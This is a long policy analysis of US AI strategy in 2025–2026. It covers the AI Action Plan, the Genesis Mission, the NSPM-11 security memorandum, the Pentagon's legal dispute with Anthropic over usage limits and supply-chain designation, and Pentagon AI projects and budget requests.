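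The second pillar mainly concerns supplying AI with computers and electricity. The AI Action Plan proposes exempting many data centres from full environmental review and opening federal land to them. It also proposes keeping old power stations running, carrying more electricity on existing lines and connecting new sources, including geothermal and nuclear plants. It calls for more chip factories, electricians and cooling technicians.

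Hardly any of this requires being ahead of another country. A hospital that reads scans faster with AI gains just as much if Chinese hospitals do the same. Being ahead matters mostly for war, setting standards and selling abroad. Exports are therefore central to the economic case for dominance, yet the third pillar's section on exporting American AI contains only one action.

### Counting the actions

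The White House (2025) advertised "over 90" actions when it released the plan, while Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a law firm's summary, counts over 100. The plan has 103 bullet points under "Recommended Policy Actions", one of which appears twice. The table sorts them by heading, except for four items under industry adoption and secure design, which are in the last row because they mainly concern the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

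| Main subject | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economy: deregulation, open models, adoption, workers, manufacturing, data centres, energy, chips, exports | 40 | 39% |
| Protection: cybersecurity, theft, export controls, tests of dangerous models, biosecurity | 21 | 20% |
| Science and AI research | 18 | 17% |
| Civilian government, courts, free speech, international bodies | 13 | 13% |
| Military and intelligence agencies | 11 | 11% |

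Of the last 11 actions, six mainly concern the Pentagon, two the intelligence agencies and three both.

This sorting is rough. The plan justifies three research actions, on making AI systems more predictable and robust, largely by the needs of defence, and it also mentions defence in the section on manufacturing. Counting those three actions and the two on manufacturing as military would raise the military and intelligence share to about 16%. The count also treats a new website as equal to an overhaul of the electricity grid, and the plan contains no budget figures to weight them by. Even so, only a small share of the plan's actions concern the armed forces and spy agencies, although its first page promises "military benefits".

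### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, Trump set up a programme dedicated to AI for science. In his executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), he told the energy secretary to build a shared computing platform for research. The platform would combine the Energy Department's supercomputers with the government's scientific data, AI models trained on that data, and robotic laboratories. AI agents would test hypotheses and direct some of the experiments.

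Trump compared the Genesis Mission in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Unlike that project, which had a single product, Genesis has six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. The Secretary of Energy had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and until 21 August 2026 to try to show the platform working on one of them.

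The best-known goal comes from the Department of Energy's (2025) launch statement, which promised to double "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering" within a decade. The goal does not appear in Trump's order, which requires annual reports on measurable advances, publications and prototypes but sets no measure of scientific productivity. The number of publications would be a poor measure, because AI can double it without doubling discoveries.

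In July 2026 officials chose 278 projects to fund under the Genesis Mission, 168 of them led by universities, 87 by national laboratories and 19 by companies. The largest, worth $60 million over three years, will use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). By October the total had reached 297 projects. The call for proposals offered $293 million, a small part of the $5 billion that Washenko (2026) reports for the whole mission, with several agencies contributing, in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*. Some of this money may not be new, though in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, an interview by Zhang (2026), Darío Gil, the official in charge, disputed reports that his office was diverting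 other research funds to Genesis.

Genesis is the most concrete scientific use of AI that the administration has ordered, and it has a military side. Nuclear weapons laboratories take part, and the Department of Energy named national security as one of the mission's three main challenges, along with energy and basic discovery. In the AI Action Plan, Trump's advisers had argued that dominance would bring scientific and economic benefits. Trump reversed this reasoning in the Genesis order, where he listed discoveries, energy and national security first, "thereby furthering America's technological dominance". Both can be true, but they leave it unclear whether dominance is the purpose of the policy or a means to something else.

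### From "military" to "security" benefits

The White House's AI website changed the plan's "military" benefits to "security" ones. By October 2026, officials had begun calling all AI "Super Intelligence" (SI), and the website's successor, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, promised "economic and security rewards" to whoever built the largest "SI ecosystem".

The softer word probably does not mark a change of policy between 2025 and 2026. The older site's list of executive orders stops on 23 July 2025, the day the plan was released, and omits the Genesis Mission, so the site's wording is likely almost as old as the plan. "Security" also includes military power. The most likely explanation for the softer word is the audience, since the newer site is mostly about school programmes and the Genesis Mission, and foreign customers may not want to hear that buying American AI strengthens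 the American military. Trump had promised military overmatch in NSPM-11 four months before the October wording.

On the older site, the White House also wrote that America must invent productive uses of AI "that the world wants to emulate", a line that is missing from the plan. This is leadership by example, which is closer to Biden's language than to "unquestioned and unchallenged".

### A plan for the country or for its largest firms?

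Critics thought dominance meant the dominance of a few companies. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry's power, said the plan was "written by Big Tech interests". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen made a similar criticism and argued that regulation can itself help innovation.

The text gives them some support. The first five actions would all remove or limit rules, and one would steer federal AI money away from states that regulate AI heavily. Another tells officials to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* says that, read broadly, this puts business ahead of consumer protection. The day after the plan came out, the White House also published a collection of praise from companies, including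 the chip designer Arm. But the praise shows only that companies liked the plan, and parts of it help their competitors or constrain industry. The plan calls for cheaper computing for start-ups and academics, and would require all federally funded research institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It also proposes testing frontier models for national security risks, which Bullock (2025) welcomed in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*.

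Sacks said that most American innovation happens in the private sector, so the government should "let the private sector cook". When the plan came out, he also promised to put workers at the centre of policy and avoid "Orwellian uses of AI". Marco Rubio, the third signatory, said that the United States had to remain the dominant force in AI to promote prosperity and protect its security.

The two sides agree that private firms would do most of the work, but disagree about whether the public would benefit from the firms' success. Market share can't resolve that disagreement, because it counts every Nvidia sale as a national gain, whatever happens to wages or prices. The Action Plan proposes studying AI's effects on jobs and productivity, but neither Sacks nor Krishnan included those effects in his definition of winning.

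## What is the "decisive and enduring AI advantage" ordered in 2026 meant for?

In NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, Trump promised that his administration would secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He did not name an adversary in the memorandum, so the phrase could cover China, Russia or a terrorist group.

The White House said at the start of the text that AI could protect American troops, "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" and maintain overmatch. Only the first two of these benefits are uses of AI.

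Trump wrote more about whether AI would be available. He promised tools that personnel could count on "when they matter most" and a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict". He evidently had American companies in mind as well as foreign enemies, because he blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

### The four pillars

Trump set out his policy under four headings:

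- **Adoption.** Agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** They should start from commercial or open-source AI and adjust it to the job. They may build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, and should share the results with other agencies where possible.
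- **Assurance.** AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Agencies must test them, secure them and make sure that no outsider can switch them off.
- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. Commanders and agency heads answer for breaches.

These headings cover how agencies should obtain AI and keep control of it. Trump left the choice of missions to the agencies, much as Biden had in NSM-25.

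The White House defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", but did not specify whose objectives. This omission matters because a company that trains a model also shapes its behaviour, and by June 2026 the Pentagon had spent months arguing with one such company about who should have the final say.

### What agencies had to do

NSPM-11 contains eleven orders with deadlines. The table lists them all, along with two important orders that have none.

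| Subject | Who had to act | Order | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | Update Directive 3000.09 and review it every year | 3 September |
| Rules for AI | Committee on National Security Systems and White House budget director | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | 3 September |
| Computing | White House science adviser and budget director | Plan secure AI computing facilities and a test range | 3 September |
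| Secret matters | Not stated | Issue a classified annex | 3 September |
| Frontier models | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence (DNI), other heads of agencies with intelligence units | Revise purchasing so that agencies can quickly take on the best models from several vendors | 3 October |
| Protecting AI companies | War, Energy, DNI and NSA | Form partnerships with willing companies against theft and attack | 3 October |
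| Shared data and models | War, Energy, DNI and NSA | Start exchanges that agencies can reach from separate secure networks | 3 October |
| Testing | NSA and DNI | Submit standard methods for testing AI systems | 3 October |
| Security | War, DNI and NSA | Write a joint strategy with minimum security practices | 3 October |
| Outside experts | Office of Personnel Management | Begin setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government | 3 October |
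| Training | DNI and War | Develop and start an AI curriculum for national security staff | 3 October |
| Foreign AI | DNI | Give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on it | None |
| Scientific work | Secretary of Energy | Use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security missions | None |

Trump wanted the new purchasing rules to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called this a tacit admission that secrecy rules and slow procurement had left the armed forces behind ordinary customers. If so, the "advantage" is meant first to give the armed forces models as good as those American consumers already have.

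The memorandum's clearest intelligence task is for the DNI to study foreign AI. This covers chips, models and applications, and also foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security, the economy or competitiveness. Trump did not limit the order to adversaries, so an ally's law restricting American AI companies could fall within it if officials judged that it harmed the United States economically.

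The partnerships with companies are partly meant to stop "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Agencies may share intelligence on threats and help companies vet their staff and secure their data centres. This continues Biden's effort to protect the American lead from spies.

### The clause against switching AI off

The most unusual demand, listed under assurance, is that agencies ensure no company or adversary has the "capability" to block, switch off, weaken or substantially change an AI system that personnel depend on, unless the government knows and approves.

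The word "capability" makes the clause stricter than a ban on interference. A company that runs the model on its own computers can turn it off even if the contract forbids it. An agency that took the clause literally would have to run its own copy on machines the company could not reach.

Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year when national security requires it, but must personally report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Waivers in Biden's framework had instead let agencies skip safety practices.

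In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, both connected these provisions to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Nguyen separated the issue of who controls an AI system after delivery from that of what the government may lawfully do with it. In his view, the clause gives the government control but leaves open who decides which uses are acceptable.

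### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Much of the government's reliance on the company developed after Trump took office. The Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a special version, in March 2025, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

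Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that existing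 law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

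Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then made formal designations under two laws. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon's case rested mainly on a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael's concern that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights". Michael also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael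 took the inquiry as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, while the case was before the courts. Two days earlier, Hegseth had rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider one of the designations.

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising its views on AI, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation under one of the two laws, the procurement statute section 3252, was unlawful. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

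Lin thought the government's behaviour didn't fit its stated fear. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a threat, he had considered declaring it essential to national security. Just after the ban, his department was still seeking a contract with the company and told it "we are very close here".

A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, voting two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations. The majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

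Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not persuade the majority, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. They wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI that remains "trapped in amber". The clause in NSPM-11 has the same problem. The government can refuse an update it dislikes, but it then has an ageing model, and its right of approval does not oblige a company to make a better one.

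The majority's reasoning could apply to any AI developer, since all of them shape their models through training. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in refusing the contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate deception, which would not cover a supplier that states its restrictions openly.

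The argument for the government is about who should make decisions in war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute said a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for treating the company as a security threat. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

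For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling blocks both the ban across the rest of government and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

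NSPM-11 aims both to get the best models quickly and to keep suppliers from having any control over their use, and the dispute shows that these aims conflict. Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing the technology and talent of a leading AI company. Analysts at Fudan University noted that the NSA was reportedly still using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, and thought Trump had designed the waivers partly for such cases.

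### NSPM-11 and NSM-25 compared

| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lead the world in safe, secure and trustworthy AI, use it for national security and help shape international rules | Secure a decisive and enduring advantage over all adversaries while protecting the chain of command |
| Named uses | Intelligence analysis and biosecurity, with general-purpose systems that agencies could share | Protecting troops and precise operations, with data and models that agencies could share |
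| Limits | A companion framework with nine prohibited uses and extra checks on high-impact ones | No censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance; a detailed policy to follow |
| Testing | A civilian institute tests companies' models before release, voluntarily; the NSA and Energy Department run classified tests for specific dangers | The NSA and DNI set methods for testing AI used in national security |
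| Suppliers | Help to guard against spies; advice on faster purchasing | Help to guard against theft; several vendors; no ability to disable deployed systems |
| Experts | Bring foreign specialists to the United States | Create a reserve of outside specialists; use special hiring and pay powers |
| Allies | Build rules with many partners; study joint development and use of AI | Develop a strategy for sharing findings about threatening foreign AI |

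The White House criticized the old memorandum much more harshly than this table suggests. Its *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* accused the memorandum of imposing "ideological mandates" and fostering dependence on single vendors. Horowitz, however, found "more continuity than change" in the policy itself. He wrote that experts from both parties had long argued that commanders should remain responsible for what AI does, and that officials had already expected to revise the rules on autonomous weapons.

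He is right about most of the tasks. Biden also wanted faster purchasing, secure computing, shared systems and better protection for AI companies. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco praised this part of the memorandum on behalf of the group Americans for Responsible Innovation as a way to modernise defence and intelligence institutions.

The limits show much less continuity. EPIC objected that nothing in NSPM-11 replaces the old framework's prohibitions and precautions. For example, the public text omits Biden's ban on removing humans from decisions about nuclear weapons. The classified annex may deal with those decisions, and the policy due on 3 September could have restored some of the other limits. Trump asked for that policy to follow the rules for civilian agencies as closely as was appropriate, so EPIC's criticism, made four days after he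 signed the memorandum, may not hold for all the rules together.

EPIC also objected to two references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional rights protect many non-citizens too. The concern has some basis, since Trump mentioned only citizens' privacy and civil liberties when he described what commanders are accountable for. He separately required respect for the Constitution, without limiting that to citizens. Small Wars Journal called the language on civil liberties unusually clear but its enforcement thin. An agency head who keeps a disfavoured supplier must tell the White House, but NSPM-11 itself requires no such report when AI is used unlawfully.

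Nguyen described testing as moving from a civilian standards body to the security agencies, but its purpose has also changed. Biden's tests were meant to find dangers to the public in models before their release. The methods ordered in NSPM-11 are mainly for checking that the government's own AI works and is secure. Trump had addressed some of the dangers to the public three days before NSPM-11, in his order on voluntary cyber assessments.

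Fudan's analysts saw a larger change in the state's relationship with AI companies. They said the administration still opposes broad regulation but now wants to see frontier models earlier and have more control over how companies supply them for security work. They also said NSPM-11 does not settle whether Congress, the courts or the president should set the limits, and called its red lines more a "policy posture" than a credible commitment. Horowitz had similar doubts. He thought the text on accountability would be a meaningful step if officials took it seriously, but questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to do so.

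The Fudan reading explains the Anthropic dispute better than Horowitz's. NSM-25 gave a supplier little reason to expect punishment for keeping a restriction the Pentagon had accepted for more than a year.

### What appeared by the deadlines?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, was the most closely watched item due on 3 September. It dates from 2012, and its last update, in January 2023, left its core unchanged, according to Garamone (2023) in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in ABC News, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The word "appropriate" is flexible and does not by itself require a person to approve each strike.

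Trump asked for the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, but did not say whether the new version should be stricter or looser. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The revision might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems, according to Small Wars Journal. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions.

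The Pentagon can revise its directive without asking Congress, so a company that accepts "all lawful uses" today has no say in how much autonomy the Pentagon later gives that company's models.

As far as public reporting shows, the Pentagon had not published a new version of the directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or signed a version without releasing it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as the centre of a Washington argument over whether there are adequate safeguards for using AI to drop bombs, so a published revision would probably have attracted attention.

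On 30 September, without waiting for a new directive, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify and strengthen military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Trump had not asked for such a command in NSPM-11, so its creation is not evidence that agencies completed the tasks he set there.

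Outsiders would struggle to check most of those tasks. The annex is secret, and Trump did not require anyone to publish the computing plan or the new purchasing rules. White House officials first review the security strategy and testing methods, and the testing methods need to become public only "where appropriate". Agencies only had to begin work on the expert reserve and the data exchanges by 3 October.

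Nguyen wanted Congress to write the main protections into law, including the revised weapons rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. If Congress enacted them, Hegseth and his successors could not remove them by rewriting a directive.

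## Which military and intelligence uses are US agencies building and paying for?

Biden and Trump both left the choice of AI missions largely to the agencies, so the agencies' own plans and budgets are better evidence of what the United States is building. The most specific plan is the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a six-page memorandum that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, five months before NSPM-11. He told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven "Pace-Setting Projects" as examples for the rest of the department to follow.

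### Seven projects

Hegseth sorted the projects into warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise", which means office work.

| Kind | Project | Purpose | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Swarm Forge | Find, test and expand new ways of fighting with AI, and against enemies who have it | Elite combat units, working with technology companies |
| Fighting | Agent Network | Develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target | Commanders and their staffs |
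| Fighting | Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations and pass lessons between simulators, developers and operations | Forces preparing for enemies with AI |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Weapons developers |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" | Not stated |
| Office | GenAI.mil | Give staff direct access to leading commercial AI models | All three million civilian and military personnel |
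| Office | Enterprise Agents | Work out a standard way to build and deploy agents for routine work | Offices across the department |

Here, an agent is a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as gathering data, analysing it and drafting a plan.

All seven projects had the same first deadline, a demonstration with their intended users by 9 July 2026. Each has a single leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the department's head of research. Hegseth did not tell anyone to publish the results, so a project could miss its deadline without the public knowing.

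The description of Agent Network is the plainest statement in any of the American texts that the government wants AI involved in killing. The project includes "kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth also called the project "decision support", which suggests that people would still make choices, but he did not say which ones. A tool of this general type was in development by June. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes its purpose and continuing worries about how much power such agents should have.

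The two intelligence projects have little to do with intelligence work as most people understand it. Open Arsenal is supposed to use technical intelligence, which is mostly the study of foreign weapons and equipment, to produce American weapons faster. Project Grant is harder to interpret. Its "dynamic pressure" might mean moving forces around, cyber operations or something else, and the memorandum's only other clue is that the pressure should have "interpretable results". The Pentagon later asked Congress for $2.4 billion for a secret programme called AI-Enabled Deterrence. The word "deterrence" is used for both Project Grant and this programme, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

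Some of the strategy is secret as well. Hegseth attached a classified annex and ordered faster work on the initiatives in it.

### Speed before caution

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials who refuse a request for data must justify the refusal within seven days, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

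He also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The department has struggled to offer even a range of suppliers that quickly. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it only on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), almost eight months after Hegseth signed the strategy.

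Managing the risks of AI did not appear to be a priority for the Pentagon in early 2026. One Pentagon office has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, citing Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office. Four months later Trump made accountability one of the four pillars of NSPM-11, so the office may have grown since.

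### What the wider strategies ask of the Pentagon

The eleven defence and intelligence actions in the AI Action Plan are much less warlike than the Pace-Setting Projects. Five come under the heading of AI adoption at the Pentagon:

- identify the skills its staff need and train them;
- plan a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems;
- list the tasks that AI should automate first, and then switch to the automated version for good;
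- agree with cloud companies that the Pentagon gets priority access to their computers in a national emergency;
- turn the senior military colleges into centres of AI research and teaching.

Two more concern secure data centres and classified computing, and another would keep the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI up to date. Under the last three, one of which is shared with the Pentagon, the spy agencies would collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, compare how quickly the United States and its rivals are adopting AI for national security, and set a standard for checking that AI systems work as they should.

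None of these actions specifies a weapon or a mission. The emergency agreements come closest to describing a war, and they treat computing power as a resource that the armed forces would need priority access to.

The two national strategies add very little, and neither would help an officer decide what to do with a frontier model. Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy lists AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the technologies that will decide future military power. The 2026 National Defense Strategy mentions AI as one way to revive American arms production, a use that the department's budget also covers.

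### What the intelligence agencies say they do

Intelligence agencies have described some of their uses of AI in public, mostly in talks and interviews by senior officials. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises publicly available material and answers questions about it. In June 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images, said it had begun circulating reports produced by AI without human involvement. The same month Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, said her office had used AI to check files on the Kennedy assassination for sensitive material before releasing them, which was much quicker than having people read every page.

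These examples cover analysis and declassification, the safest parts of the work to discuss. They don't show how the agencies use AI to intercept messages, choose whom to watch or break into foreign networks. The NSA does speak publicly about its AI Security Center, but the center does defensive work, advising on how to protect AI systems from attack.

NSPM-11 also directs the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the companies that make frontier AI models, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

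The armed forces are somewhat more open about cyber operations, at least defensive ones. Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of AI agents, including network analysts, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). These teams defend military networks. Mapping out a team is far from deploying one, but it shows that the Army is considering replacing whole jobs as well as giving its staff better tools.

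### Office work

Office work comes last in Hegseth's list but has produced much of the visible activity. In October 2026 the Pentagon began a pilot programme that uses AI to help manage classified and other sensitive information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) quoted a memo that blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". The following month officials said that big changes to how the department audits its accounts depended on the War Data Platform (Vincent, 2026, *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*). The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs most of these programmes, describes the platform as a common data layer on which the department can build agents and other applications.

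Secrecy makes office work look like a larger share of military AI use than it is, because the Pentagon can announce accounting improvements but would keep a better way of choosing targets secret. Even so, an organization of three million people has an enormous amount of paperwork, which current models handle well.

### AI in operations

Maven, the oldest of the major military AI programmes, began in 2017 to spot objects in drone video. The department's AI office now describes the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, as a tactical platform that combines data from many sensors and detects objects in real time.

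US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026). Their *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary and not an official account, concludes that AI is "now at the heart of American warfighting". The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, had reported in March that the software suggested and ranked targets. If that is right, the armed forces were already doing some of what Agent Network was set up to develop, and with a model that Trump had ordered every agency to stop using.

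The only public evidence of Claude's part in the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January comes from press reports. Its role is not public, and it might have planned a route or summarised a weather report.

Neither case shows how much difference AI made, because the United States had far stronger forces than Iran or Venezuela and would have expected to win either conflict even without a language model.

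### What the Pentagon asked for

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy" in the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the sum as follows.

| Item | $ billion | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing | 46.0 | Government-owned data centres, regional centres at home and abroad, and portable computers for the field |
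| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | Machines for use in the air, on and under water, and on land |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 | Protection for more than 250 sites |
| Logistics for unmanned systems | 13.5 | Leased sites and thousands of container platforms |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software and controls that let unmanned systems work together |
| Training and personnel | 4.3 | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep |
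| AI-Enabled Deterrence | 2.4 | Secret |
| Pace-Setting Projects | 0.5 | Additional money for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

Much of this money isn't for AI. The five drone items total $53.6 billion, more than half of which would go to logistics and shooting down drones. Collaborative autonomy, the item that is most clearly AI, makes up about 8% of the total.

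The budget request matches the strategy most closely on computing. Hegseth had promised "substantial resources" for it, and the request includes $46 billion. He had also planned to use the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies were investing, whereas the request stresses machines that the government owns. Officials said this would be more efficient because buying clusters of chips piecemeal had become wasteful. Ownership would also make it much harder for suppliers to switch off models running on the Pentagon's machines, an advantage the officials did not mention. Trump demanded that protection six weeks later in NSPM-11.

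The AI strategy and the spending agree less well on drones. Hegseth did not use the word "drone" in the strategy, and the nearest of its seven projects, Swarm Forge, is a method for testing ideas. He has a separate initiative for drones, so this is not a contradiction. But someone who read only the AI strategy would expect most of the money to go into agents and simulations, and would miss the largest purchase of AI-related weapons.

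The seven projects would get less than half of one percent of the request. This share understates their importance, because software is cheap compared with hardware and the projects can also draw on existing programmes, money that Congress approved in 2025 and the new computing centres.

No such comparison is possible for the spy agencies because the Director of National Intelligence publishes the total intelligence budget but not what it pays for.

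### What Congress is willing to pay

The Pentagon has not received most of this money and probably won't. It asked for all $102.5 billion as "mandatory" funding, which Congress would have had to approve through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority.

Relying on reconciliation was riskiest for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a small office that took over a Biden-era programme for buying thousands of cheap drones. The group received $225.9 million in 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, with only $1 billion in the ordinary budget and the rest to come through reconciliation, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest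 one-year increase for any defence programme or office. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the department chose reconciliation partly because it allows more time to spend the money, which suits technology that changes quickly.

By late November, reconciliation looked very unlikely. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for it and that he expected a total defence budget closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion Trump had sought (Beinart 2026, *Coons: Congress ‘Out Of Time’ To Do Reconciliation*).

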